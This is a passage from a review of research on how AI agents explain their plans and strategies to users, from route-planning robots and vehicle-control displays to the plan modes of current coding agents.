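| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people did no better than guessing (50%) when the robot had the wrong priorities, which is when a user needs to object. Explanations helped a great deal, but a typical participant would still misjudge one in four of these routes.

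Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 4. Explanations raised the average by 0.42 points, from about 2.8. A mismatch in priorities made people much less accurate but had almost no effect on their confidence, so they evidently did not notice that they were doing worse.

It is less clear which part of the explanation helped. Participants had exact prices and could use a calculator, so anyone who saw an alternative could work out whether it was cheaper. A plain table of alternatives might have worked as well as the full explanation, but no group received one. The experiment is good evidence that seeing well-chosen alternatives helps people judge a plan, but weaker evidence that they understood the robot's priorities, since nobody had to predict what it would do next.

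### Goals that rule each other out

The weighted sum only works if someone has assigned a weight to each priority. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, assume that users often can't do this. In their system, the user has a list of wishes and a limited amount of a resource such as fuel or time. She ticks the wishes she insists on, gets a plan, and can ask why it leaves out another wish. The answer lists what she would have to give up to include it. She then changes her selection and tries again.

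The answers come from *minimal unsolvable goal subsets*. Each is a set of goals that no plan within the budget can achieve together, although dropping any one goal would make the rest achievable. A selection of goals is achievable exactly when it contains none of these sets, so a program that has found them all can answer every question about which goals are compatible.

Eifler and Hoffmann's example has five parcels, numbered 0 to 4, and two trucks with three units of fuel each. Every stretch of road uses one unit. There are eleven wishes, including deliveries, roads to avoid and parcels that should travel in the same truck, and the program finds ten conflicts among them. Four of the ten are:

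- Parcel 4 goes to the post office. Parcel 4 goes to the packing station.
- The red truck avoids the road between the café and the packing station. Parcels 0 and 2 travel in the same truck.
- Parcel 1 reaches the green house. Parcel 3 reaches the orange house. Parcels 2 and 3 travel in the same truck.
- Parcel 3 reaches the orange house. Parcel 4 goes to the packing station. Parcels 2 and 3 travel in the same truck. The blue truck visits the café.

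The conflict over parcel 4 is obvious, because it can't end up in two places. The other conflicts depend on the map and the fuel. Suppose the current plan delivers parcel 3 and carries parcels 2 and 3 in the same truck, and the user asks why it doesn't deliver parcel 1. Those three wishes conflict, so the system can answer that to deliver parcel 1, she would have to give up either the delivery of parcel 3 or the shared truck.

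Given the full list of conflicts, a plan can satisfy at most seven of the eleven wishes, and several plans do. One delivers all five parcels but puts parcels 2 and 3 in different trucks. Another puts those two in the same truck but leaves parcel 1 undelivered. The method leaves the choice to the user.

Replanning with the user's suggestion, as in Krarup and colleagues' method, produces one alternative plan, and a better one may exist. A conflict between goals applies to every plan within the budget, but it does not show why the goals conflict, for instance whether the trucks run out of fuel or a road is missing. The system also has to find all the conflicts before it can answer every possible question, and there may be many; a later task with 14 wishes had 102 conflicts.

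### Finding better compromises

Eifler and Hoffmann first tried the system on six planning researchers from their own group at Saarland University. They gave each wish a value of one to three points and asked the participants to find the plan with the highest total. Three participants could ask questions and three could not. All three who could ask questions reached 9 points, in an average of 6.3 attempts. Of the others, one gave up after five attempts, and the other two used all ten allowed and averaged 8.5 points.

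The scores prove very little because the pilot had so few participants, all of them experts who knew the theory. The pilot did reveal a practical problem. Participants could only ask questions about an existing plan, but almost all of them began by selecting a combination of wishes that no plan could satisfy. Most complained that they couldn't ask why their selection was impossible, and the next version of the system let them.

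The main study, reported in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022), used three tasks with 100 participants each, half of whom had access to explanations. Many people took part in more than one task. In *Parent's Afternoon*, a parent must fit shopping, sport and music lessons around opening times. *Transport* is a larger problem about transporting parcels. In *Rovers*, a Mars rover with limited power and storage must collect data and send it during certain time windows. Participants earned £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50 for a high-scoring plan.

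| Task | Wishes | Conflicts | Scores of people who could ask questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's Afternoon | 13 | 25 | Significantly higher throughout |
| Transport | 15 | 37 | Significantly higher from 15 minutes onwards |
| Rovers | 14 | 102 | No significant difference over most of the session |

In Transport, both groups improved at a similar rate at first. The people without explanations then slowed down, while the others kept finding better compromises. In Rovers, the people with explanations were quicker at first, but the others caught up. Experience with the software mattered more there, and people who had already done another task scored higher than newcomers. Explanations seemed to help these returning participants more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

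People rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in all three tasks, including Rovers, where the explanations had no clear effect on the final score. Shymanski and colleagues found the same gap between satisfaction and results with pension advice.

The comparison is also biased because Eifler and colleagues removed people who never asked a question from the explanation group, but could not remove the equivalent people from the other group, where nobody could ask questions. These removals were the main reason the study lost a quarter of its first-time users. If people who ignore a new feature also try less hard, the explanation group would have scored higher even with useless explanations. The results therefore show how well explanations work for people who use them, and probably overstate the benefit of adding them to a product.

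*Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, reports an earlier version of the study, with 40 participants per task, and describes their behaviour in more detail. Many stopped once they had 60 per cent of the possible points, which was enough for the lowest bonus. Some found the answers hard to interpret. Three were unsure whether fulfilling a wish meant giving up all the other wishes in a conflict or just one, which is all the definition requires.

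That study asked participants who had been given no explanations what they would have liked to know. Seven wanted to see which wishes were incompatible, and 13 wanted help with the rules of the task, such as whether a child's guitar could stay at the music lesson. A system that only explains trade-offs would not answer that question, although the answer affects which plans the user thinks are possible.

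### Two plans for uncrewed vehicles

Military researchers have studied a simpler decision, in which an agent recommends one of two plans and a human operator accepts it or takes the other. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. The agent's recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. The operator therefore had to compare the agent's plan with messages that arrived separately, as the Milan traveller would compare her plan with a message about a new meeting time.

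Every participant used three displays. The basic one showed the two plans. Another added the agent's reasoning, in text and in a wheel-shaped chart whose segments stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display also showed what the agent was unsure about, for example how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

Bhaskara (2017) gives the accuracy figures in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables*, a review for the Australian defence department's research group. The figures for the basic display can be calculated from the improvements listed in the review.

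| Display | Accepted the agent's plan when it was right | Rejected the agent's plan when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Since the agent was right in five of every eight missions, these figures imply that operators made the right decision about 68, 80 and 86 per cent of the time. Someone who always agreed with the agent would have scored 63 per cent. The reasoning helped operators accept good plans and reject bad ones. Adding the uncertainty led them to reject many more bad plans but hardly changed how often they accepted good ones.

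Operators also trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one, even though they rejected more of its bad advice. This combination is a better sign of calibrated trust than a high trust rating alone. They took no longer to decide and did not report a higher workload.

Later experiments have had less encouraging results for bad plans. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students a similar task with 200 missions each. For each mission, the students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles, using the mission's fixed weights for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. The agent recommended the wrong vehicle a quarter of the time because it had either overlooked something, such as rain, or miscalculated its effect.

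For half of the missions, students saw only how much weight the agent gave to each factor. For the other half, they also saw which vehicle it considered better on each factor and how it had calculated the scores. This fuller display contained all the information they needed to catch a mistake. For example, if the agent had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its chart.

Students accepted good advice more often with the fuller display. Among those who saw no other information about the agent's reliability, the rate rose from 85 to 91 per cent, but the rate at which they rejected bad advice barely changed, from 72 to 73 per cent. With the fuller display, they also decided about a second faster, found the work slightly easier and trusted the agent more. A statistical measure of bias showed that they were more inclined to agree with the agent whether it was right or wrong.

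About half of the students also saw whether the agent was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation, which they knew meant 90 or 60 per cent. This did not improve their overall accuracy or their ability to tell good plans from bad ones. When the agent was less confident, they were more suspicious of its advice in general, rejecting more of the bad advice (74 per cent, against 64 per cent when it was highly confident) but also accepting less of the good advice (87 per cent, against 91 per cent).

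One possible reason for the difference from Mercado and colleagues' results is how often the agent was wrong. Its error rate was 38 per cent in their experiment and 25 per cent in this one, and people may check less carefully when an agent is usually right. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Gegoff and others that fits this idea, in which a fuller display helped people reject bad advice from a less reliable agent but did not stop them from relying too much on a more reliable one. Another possible reason is that Mercado and colleagues' fullest display pointed to specific doubts about the task, which gave the operator something to check, whereas a label such as "somewhat confident" does not.

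More detail can also make people's decisions worse. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which an agent recommended route changes for a convoy. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, people accepted fewer bad recommendations. When it also gave the age of the fog report, the benefit disappeared. The extra detail was accurate, but people had to work out whether an hour-old report still mattered. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which a display with more information made people worse at rejecting bad advice.

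The evidence on trust is mixed too. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two experiments in which operators trusted the agent more as it revealed more, but adding its uncertainty did not increase their trust further. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, warn that showing uncertainty may reduce trust and make the display seem less usable. A designer who judged displays by how much people liked or trusted them might therefore remove the uncertainty information, which had helped operators most with bad plans in the work by Mercado and colleagues.

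### Strategies that depend on other people

The value of a strategy often depends on how others respond to it. Orner, Maksimov and colleagues studied this in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the great powers of Europe and need allies to win. They chose a version in which players can't talk, so players can send messages only by attacking or supporting a neighbour.

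A program explains a strategy by simulating the next turn many times. It can then show how much each player would gain or lose, which players share interests and what the others will probably do. The researchers showed experienced players a strategy next to a weaker alternative and asked how willing they were to choose each, before and after an explanation.

The analysis covered 23 players. After an explanation that combined all three kinds of information, 65 per cent were more willing to choose the stronger strategy and 57 per cent were less willing to choose the weaker one. Forty-one per cent also gave a higher rating to their understanding of how their preferred strategy would affect friends and enemies, compared with 23 per cent after seeing only the other players' probable moves.

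These results show that the explanations were persuasive. Because the same simulations identified the stronger strategy and produced the explanation, a player who simply followed the numbers would appear to have improved. The simulations were never wrong in this experiment, so it could not test whether players would notice errors.

A second experiment used a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which three agents built on the language model GPT-4 send each other messages and try to stay out of prison. The 33 participants chose which of two messages an agent should send. In 73 per cent of cases, they moved towards the message that the simulations favoured. Orner and colleagues left out the other agents' probable moves this time, partly because they had found these unreliable with language models. To get a single prediction, they had the model always pick its most likely next word, but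 this sometimes produced an outcome that was improbable when the model ran with its usual randomness. An explanation of the form "if you do this, they will do that" can therefore mislead even when the same model produces both the prediction and the behaviour.

### Priorities that users may not know

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided what participants should want. Sukkerd and colleagues set prices, Eifler and colleagues assigned points, and Tatasciore and colleagues fixed the weights for each mission. This made sense because an experiment needs a correct answer to score people against, and people recruited online have no real opinion about questions such as which parcels should share a truck.

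But assigned priorities remove much of the difficulty of a real choice. Eifler and Hoffmann admit that giving each wish a number of points contradicts the premise of their method, which is meant for people who can't express their preferences as numbers. Once the points are known, an ordinary planner could find the highest-scoring plan without the user's help, and there would be little need for an explanation.

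The Milan traveller probably knows that she wants to save money and must not be late. She is much less likely to know whether avoiding the risk of a train breakdown is worth €75 to her. She may form a view only when she sees the two options side by side. Eifler and colleagues similarly expect that, in practice, a wish that seemed important may lose its appeal when it turns out to rule out many others. Their experiment could not show this because the points stayed the same throughout.

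A user without fixed priorities may also be easier to persuade. When the robot in Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment stated that a gain wasn't worth the loss, participants could check this against their list of prices. The traveller has no such list and could adopt the agent's judgement without thinking about it. This is a realistic worry because the students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment became more inclined to agree with the agent even though they had exact weights in front of them.

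An explanation based on weights carries more of this risk than a list of conflicts because it includes the agent's opinion about what matters. The list only sets out what is possible, so it is better suited to someone who is still deciding, although she has to do more of the work herself. No experiment here compared the two on the same task.

Eifler and Hoffmann suggest testing people who have preferences of their own, such as students planning next term's courses. Scoring these participants would be harder. A student might give up her free Fridays after seeing that they clash with three courses she wanted. Her final timetable wouldn't show whether she understood her options better or let the software steer her away from something she cared about. Researchers would have to ask her reasons, or check a few weeks into the term whether she still wanted that timetable.

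## Experiments on what people understand, and on timing

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether people could judge a robot's route, but not whether they understood the strategy behind it. Other researchers have studied what people learn from an explanation of a whole strategy or of a single action, and whether it matters if the explanation comes before or after the agent acts.

Many of the agents in these experiments were trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much numerical reward as possible. It learns a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The policy is the closest thing the agent has to a strategy, but it contains no beliefs or goals that a program could look up, so researchers have to infer the strategy from the agent's behaviour or from the rewards it expects.

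### Preferring to hear about the strategy

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, used an agent that crosses a small grid while avoiding traps and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, rather than right as far as the wall and then up. To answer, a program builds a second policy that leans towards the user's suggestion:

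Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + U(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s*, and U is a bonus for the actions the user suggested. Near the agent's current position, the bonus is large enough that the simulated agent chooses those actions. The bonus fades further away, so the simulated agent gradually returns to its own policy. The program simulates both policies and reports how their consequences differ, for example that one route leads into a trap. Krarup and colleagues get a similar comparison by adding a constraint to a planning model.

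In one study, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations and said which one helped them understand the agent better. Some explanations covered only the next action and others the whole policy. Participants favoured explanations that covered the strategy and gave plenty of information.

This was a pilot survey of preferences, so it can't show that people who read about the strategy understood more. The task also put explanations of single actions at a disadvantage because, as van der Waa and colleagues point out, the best next move was usually obvious and explaining it may have seemed trivial. The Milan traveller would probably find it just as pointless to read why the agent had ordered a taxi to her hotel.

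### Working out an agent's priorities

Septon and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether people understood agents' priorities. They trained agents with different priorities to drive on a motorway or play the video game Pacman. One Pacman agent mainly pursued ordinary pills, another power pills, and a third the blue ghosts that Pacman can eat after swallowing a power pill. Participants had to say which of two aims an agent prioritised, or whether it gave both equal priority.

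One group watched a summary of each agent's strategy, made up of short clips from the moments when its choice mattered most. In the driving task, a program measured the importance of a situation by the gap between the best and worst actions available:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Another group watched clips from random moments. Two more groups saw still pictures of important or random moments, each with a bar chart that explained a single decision by splitting the agent's expected reward into parts, such as pills, ghosts and the penalty for dying.

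The analysis covered 127 people for driving and 159 for Pacman. The charts made people more accurate in both tasks, whichever moments they illustrated. Clips of important moments were better than random clips only in Pacman. Overall, people who saw charts of important moments did no better than people who saw charts of random ones, although combining charts with important moments seemed to help when an agent's priorities were close. For example, one driving agent earned eight points for speeding up and five for changing lanes. People ranked its priorities correctly 55 per cent of the time with charts of important moments and 44 per cent with charts of random ones. With clips alone, they were correct 26 per cent of the time for important moments and 18 per cent for random ones.

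Explanations of single decisions therefore taught people more about the strategy than a summary of the agent's behaviour did. The charts probably worked better because they showed the agent's priorities, whereas people who watched the clips had to infer them. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the charts may have suited their questions especially well, since those were about priorities. Even so, the Milan traveller would probably learn more from one sentence saying that punctuality outweighed cost than from a list of ten trips the agent had booked.

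*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) explains single decisions with "what if" pictures, which show a game situation altered just enough to make the agent act differently. For example, if Pacman doesn't take the shortest path to a pill, but does take it in an altered picture without the ghost, the viewer can conclude that the ghost had kept it away.

For each of three Pacman agents, the 81 participants saw five situations and the action the agent took in each, then picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy. Participants who saw no altered pictures identified an average of 0.8 of the three strategies. The average was 1.18 for those who saw pictures made by an older method and 1.65 for those who saw pictures made by the new method.

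Participants then chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, either to score points or to survive. The pictures made no significant difference to these choices. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing well also requires knowing the game. An aggressive agent can score highly by eating blue ghosts, but many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more. Similarly, a traveller may understand that her agent tries to leave spare time before meetings and still not know whether landing at 08:10 is too late.

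The people who saw the new pictures were no more satisfied than those who saw none, and those who saw the older ones were significantly less satisfied. Some participants complained about visual flaws.

The gain in comprehension may be smaller than it looks. The researchers excluded people who never looked at the altered pictures, but this rule could not exclude anyone from the group that had no pictures. After all exclusions, 23 of the 30 people given the new pictures remained, compared with all 30 in the group without pictures. Eifler and colleagues' experiments had the same bias. The pictures were also often wrong about what the agents would do. When the researchers gave the altered situations to the Pacman agents, the agents took the intended action only 46 to 59 per cent of the time.

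Both Pacman studies used fully trained agents, and participants saw the agents' behaviour. The results are therefore about interpreting observed behaviour. Reading a strategy before the agent acts is harder in one respect, because the reader has no behaviour to check it against.

### Saying what an action makes possible

An explanation of one action can contain part of the strategy if it includes what the action is for. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) began by asking how people themselves explain an agent's behaviour. Thirty people watched agents play StarCraft II, a game about building a base and an army, and wrote 240 explanations. The explanations mostly referred to a later action that depended on the current one. Psychologists call this an *opportunity chain*, in which A makes B possible and B causes C.

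The researchers then wrote a program to produce such explanations. If a user asks why the agent is training soldiers, an ordinary causal explanation is that it needs more units to destroy the enemy's army and buildings. The new version adds that training soldiers makes an attack possible. The Milan agent could similarly say that it chose the Wednesday flight because this leaves Thursday's early flight as a backup.

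In the main experiment, 90 people each went through three game scenarios, one without explanations, one with causal explanations and one with explanations that named the later action. They watched clips, asked "why" and "why not" questions and then predicted what the agent would do in four new clips. In a scenario where they had to help the agent, they said what they themselves would do next. Outcomes were better overall with explanations that named the later action than with causal explanations or none. This evidence is more convincing than a preference survey because people had to apply what they had learned to new situations.

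The agent had no written plan, so a separate neural network guessed the later action from records of earlier play. The method also uses a simplified copy of the agent's policy. The copy predicted the agent's next action 97 per cent of the time in StarCraft II, but only 68 per cent in a simulated walking task. An agent with a written plan could look up the later step, avoiding some of this guesswork.

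### Adding reasons and leaving out steps

Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, studied planned routes, which are closer to the plans a user would approve. They showed 100 people three maps, each with a robot's route and seven versions of an explanation. The simplest was only that the robot would move east at a certain square. Others added a reason, either that the move led to the shortest route or that it left the most choices open later.

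Another version described the robot's choice only at *critical* squares, where the direction makes a real difference. At one square in the researchers' example, the expected journey is 5.7 moves going east and 9.7 going south, so the 4-move difference makes the square critical.

Participants rated how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it to be correct. Adding either reason raised their understanding ratings. Mentioning only the critical squares lowered the ratings but shortened reading time. The version that combined both reasons with the critical squares was also quicker to read than a full list of moves. The researchers had hoped it would raise understanding too, but it did not. Trust rose when the reason given was a shorter route and hardly changed when it was flexibility.

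When participants in Chen and colleagues' study chose between a full list of the robot's moves and a list of only the critical ones, 58 per cent preferred the full list and 26 per cent the shorter one. The shorter list may simply have made them feel less informed. The study did not test whether they understood the robot's strategy, and they might have grasped it without the omitted moves, which made no difference to the outcome.

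Winikoff shortened explanations differently, by dropping reasons that apply equally to the user's alternative. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and options, the typical length of these contrastive explanations stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten items. Winikoff also tested the explanations on people, using three scenarios for each of two agents, a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. After reading what the agent had done, participants received a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. Winikoff kept 104 of the 161 responses, excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

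Contrastive explanations led to higher trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot and the drone was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, between 3.0 and 3.2 for both with full ones, and 3.33 and 3.5 with no explanation. Neither kind of explanation led to significantly higher trust than none. In two scenarios, people who read no explanation were significantly more confident that the agent had done the right thing than people who read a full one. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complicated.

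Participants rated their understanding higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones in only one of the six scenarios. This is weak evidence, because the result was just below the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.041) and was one of six tests. Participants preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two, and had no clear favourite in the other two.

A contrastive explanation can fail to answer the user's question. In one scenario, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the explanation covered why it had not flipped it by throwing. The pancake had to be ready in either case, so the explanation left that reason out. A user who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would have learned nothing useful. An agent that volunteers a comparison before acting could have the same problem, because it has to guess which alternative the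 user has in mind.

Driving behaviour is a more objective measure than ratings. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment by Koo and others in which a partly automated car explained how it was about to act, why, or both. People drove most safely when they heard both and least safely when they heard only how. *Tell Me Why (and What)! Self-Explanations for Autonomous Social Robot Behavior* (Stange, 2022) reports that social robots could make their behaviour seem more understandable and desirable by explaining it, and that causally structured explanations helped more than simpler ones.

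### Before or after the action

Koo's experiment included no explanations after the action, so it could not show whether timing mattered. Du and colleagues compared explanations given before and after the action in a driving simulator with 32 people. The simulated car did all the driving. Each participant took four drives of six to eight minutes, each with three unexpected events, such as a stopped truck or a police vehicle.

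On one drive, the car gave no explanation. On another, it explained its action seven seconds beforehand, for example by saying that an oversized vehicle was blocking the road and that the car was slowing down. On a third, it gave a similar explanation within a second after acting. On the remaining drive, it described the situation and asked for permission to act.

| Outcome | Effect of explaining before acting |
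|---|---|
| Trust rating | Higher than on each of the other three drives |
| Trust ranking | Higher than with no explanation or a later one, but not clearly different from asking permission |
| Preference | Higher than with no explanation or a request for permission |
| Anxiety | No significant difference between the drives |
| Mental workload | No significant difference, though the average was lowest |

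When the researchers averaged the drives with earlier and later explanations, trust was no higher than with the silent car, so explanations as such did not raise it. Similarly, in an experiment by Körber and others that Du and colleagues describe, explanations after the event made people feel that they understood the system better but did not significantly increase their trust.

Participants preferred the car that explained itself and went ahead, and they rated the car that asked for permission as less intelligent. They may have wondered why it couldn't decide for itself, or found it a burden to judge each situation quickly. A traveller with an evening to consider her agent's plan is under much less pressure, so this result doesn't show that she would dislike an approval step.

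The experiment has two main weaknesses as evidence about timing. Different events happened on different drives, so the events could have caused some of the gap in trust. The researchers also measured only attitudes, and a passenger can trust a car more after a warning without understanding its strategy any better.

LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, tested how well people understood a robot's failures, rather than its strategy. The robot had to pick up a screw and put it in a tray, while an experimenter deliberately caused problems. In one version of the software, the robot said only that it could not complete its task. In another, it named the step that had failed, for example saying that it could not pick up the screw because it had failed to detect one. In the third, it checked its assumptions as it worked and, before attempting a step that was likely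 to fail, warned which assumption no longer held.

Each of the 186 participants watched three videos, which together covered every version and every kind of failure, and chose the cause of each failure from a list. The table shows how many chose correctly.

| Cause of the failure | Robot reported only that it had failed | Robot named the failed step afterwards | Robot named the cause in advance |
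|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone had moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The tray was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

People who heard only that the robot had failed rated their confidence in their answers at 5.2 out of 7 on average, although about six in ten were wrong. Trust was highest with the early warnings, at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the later explanations and 3.7 for the failure message alone. Of the 186 participants, 127 preferred the early warnings.

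The early warnings also contained better information, so the experiment can't separate the effects of timing and content. People might have done just as well if the robot had named the cause afterwards. But the robot learned the cause from the same checks that let it warn people early. If the Milan agent checked for seats on Thursday's early flight before relying on it as a backup, it too could tell the traveller early exactly what was wrong.

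Explaining early can also have a negative effect. In *Explaining Before or After Acting?* (2021), Stange and Kopp report an experiment in which a social robot did something undesirable and explained it either beforehand or afterwards. People found the behaviour less desirable when the robot explained it first, although Stange and Kopp had expected this to help. Exploratory analyses suggested that people also felt less uncertain about what would happen next, but felt less in control, trusted the robot less and were less keen to have contact with it.

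The type of behaviour may explain much of the difference from the driving experiment. The car's actions were surprising but reasonable, so hearing the reason first could reassure people. A robot that explains an unwelcome action and then carries it out may seem to be announcing a decision. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad here, since a user should be wary of a plan she dislikes. The loss of control is more worrying, because the main purpose of explaining a plan early is to let the user change it.

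Agents also have options besides explaining before or after they act. In *When2Talk* (2026), researchers asked 41 people about an in-car agent that could speak at once, wait or stay silent. The reasons people gave concerned how serious the event was, what the passenger was doing and whether the information would still be useful later. They also mentioned how they would interpret silence and whether they needed confirmation.

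### Tested understanding and reported feelings

Only four of the studies in the table below tested what people understood. In the others, researchers relied on participants' own ratings or choices.

| Study | Test of comprehension | What people rated or chose | What the explanation covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Waa and colleagues | None | Preferred explanation | Upcoming moves |
| Septon and colleagues | Ranking the agent's aims | Confidence, satisfaction | Recorded behaviour |
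| Huber and colleagues | Identifying the objects that mattered to the agent | Satisfaction | Recorded behaviour |
| Madumal and colleagues | Mainly predicting the agent's next action | Satisfaction | Recorded behaviour |
| Chen and colleagues | None | Understanding, trust, preference | A planned route |
| Winikoff | None | Understanding, trust, preference | A completed action |
| Du and colleagues | None | Trust, preference, anxiety, workload | Upcoming or completed actions |
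| LeMasurier and colleagues | Identifying the cause of a failure | Trust, confidence, preference | Expected or completed failures |

None of these researchers explained a strategy before the agent acted and then tested whether people understood it. Such an experiment could use the Milan trip. Before the agent booked anything, one group would read the list of four bookings and another would read the full explanation, with its reason, assumptions and rejected options. A third group would read the same explanation after the agent had booked. All three groups would then predict what the agent would have done if the evening flight had been full, or if the meeting had started at 14:00.

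## Plan review in products now in use

Software developers already review agents' plans as part of their work. Several companies' coding agents, which read and change a project's files, have a plan mode for tasks that need some thought first. A language model writes these plans, so there is no formal model to check them against, and the developer has to judge them by reading.

### From request to approval

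*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a feature that needs a new component in a program's user interface. In plan mode, the agent reads related files to learn where the component belongs and how nearby components work. It also runs commands to trace how data moves between the interface and the rest of the program. It then drafts a plan that lists the files it would change and describes the changes, which the developer can revise before the agent edits anything.

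Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the current procedure for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The developer presses a keyboard shortcut or types "/plan" before a request. Claude then reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but it can't edit the project's source code. When the plan is ready, the developer has three choices:

- Approve the plan and let Claude carry it out in *auto mode*, where a second AI model reviews its actions and the developer sees few requests for permission.
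- Approve the plan and review each edit individually.
- Keep planning and tell Claude what to change.

The developer can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite parts of it. If she chooses the auto mode option, she accepts the strategy and also gives up most of the later checks that might have shown her it was a poor one.

The restriction on editing seems to have become firmer. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, Ronacher (2025) found in December 2025 that the tools for changing files were still available and that only written instructions to the model discouraged their use. Anthropic now says that edits stay blocked until the developer approves the plan, except in sessions where she has made it possible to bypass all permission checks.

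OpenAI's *Best practices* for Codex, its coding agent, recommends plan mode when a task is complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. In this mode, Codex gathers information and asks clarifying questions before it builds the plan. OpenAI's *Improve plan mode prompt*, an early 2026 version of the mode's instructions that has since been revised, shows how the company wanted the model to choose its questions.

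That version separated facts the model could look up from preferences that only the user could supply. The model had to search for facts before asking about them. For a preference or trade-off, it had to ask early, offer two to four mutually exclusive options and recommend one. If the user didn't answer, it would go ahead with its recommendation and record it in the plan as an assumption. It could write the final plan only when any remaining unknowns were minor, and the plan had to list them.

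An agent following these rules for the Milan trip would look up the timetables without asking the traveller. It would then ask whether she preferred the evening flight, the early flight or the night train, and recommend the evening flight. If she ignored the question, the plan would at least include a line such as "Assumes that arriving on time matters more than cost."

Cursor's *Plan Mode* describes a similar sequence for the company's coding tool, except that the questions come before the research. The developer reviews the plan, edits it through chat or directly in the file, and clicks a button to start the work. If the result isn't what she wanted, Cursor advises her to undo the changes, make the plan more specific and run it again, which it says is often faster than correcting the agent's work.

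Google's Gemini CLI also has a plan mode, which lets the agent research and ask questions before it proposes a strategy. Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026), in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, explain that the agent can use only some of its tools in this mode and can't modify any files except its own plans. When it needs a decision about the software's structure, it can offer the developer options instead of guessing.

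These products don't require a plan for every task. On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team subscriptions, Claude Code sessions normally start in auto mode, which encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Sessions on Enterprise subscriptions start in a manual mode, where the developer approves most actions one at a time and so sees each step, but not necessarily the strategy behind it.

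Some products try to identify which tasks need a plan. Cursor suggests plan mode when a request contains words that indicate a complex task. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a coding agent for data work that normally starts on a task immediately but may propose planning if there are several valid approaches with significant trade-offs. A strategy explanation is most useful in this situation, but the agent has to recognize it. "Get me to a meeting in Milan on Thursday morning" sounds like a simple request, and an agent that saw only one sensible way to travel would have no reason to propose a plan.

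### What goes into the plan

The makers ask for different parts of a rationale. Anthropic's documentation sets no required contents for a plan, but Ronacher reproduces much of the prompt that Claude received in December 2025. It divided planning into four phases: understanding the request, designing an approach, checking it against the user's intentions and writing the final plan. In the last phase, Claude had to "include only your recommended approach, not all alternatives". It also had to name the most important files and keep the plan short enough to scan quickly.

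OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025) provides an optional template for long tasks. An agent using the template must log every decision with its rationale, repeat any assumption it relies on and explain how it resolved ambiguities. It doesn't have to record the approaches it rejected, although a good rationale would often include them.

| Product and source of its rules | Reasons | Assumptions | Other approaches |
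|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, prompt from December 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Left out of the plan |
| Codex, prompt from early 2026 | Not mentioned | Listed in the plan | Offered as options in earlier questions |
| Codex, optional template for long tasks | Required for every decision | Required | Not required |
| Cursor, product documentation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

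Cursor describes its agent's plan as a file with to-dos, file paths and references to code. It recommends plan mode for features "with multiple valid approaches", but doesn't promise in its documentation that the plan will compare them. JetBrains asks for more from its coding agent Junie, whose plans record the scope of the work, the key decisions and the reasoning behind them. An agent may include more in a plan than its maker asks for, and the developer can always request the missing parts.

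One likely reason plans leave out alternatives is that a plan has two uses. Felder and colleagues point out that the developer checks it and the agent then works from it as a detailed instruction. The developer may find the rejected designs the most useful part, but the agent needs exact file names and has little use for approaches it won't take. A discussion of three designs might even confuse it.

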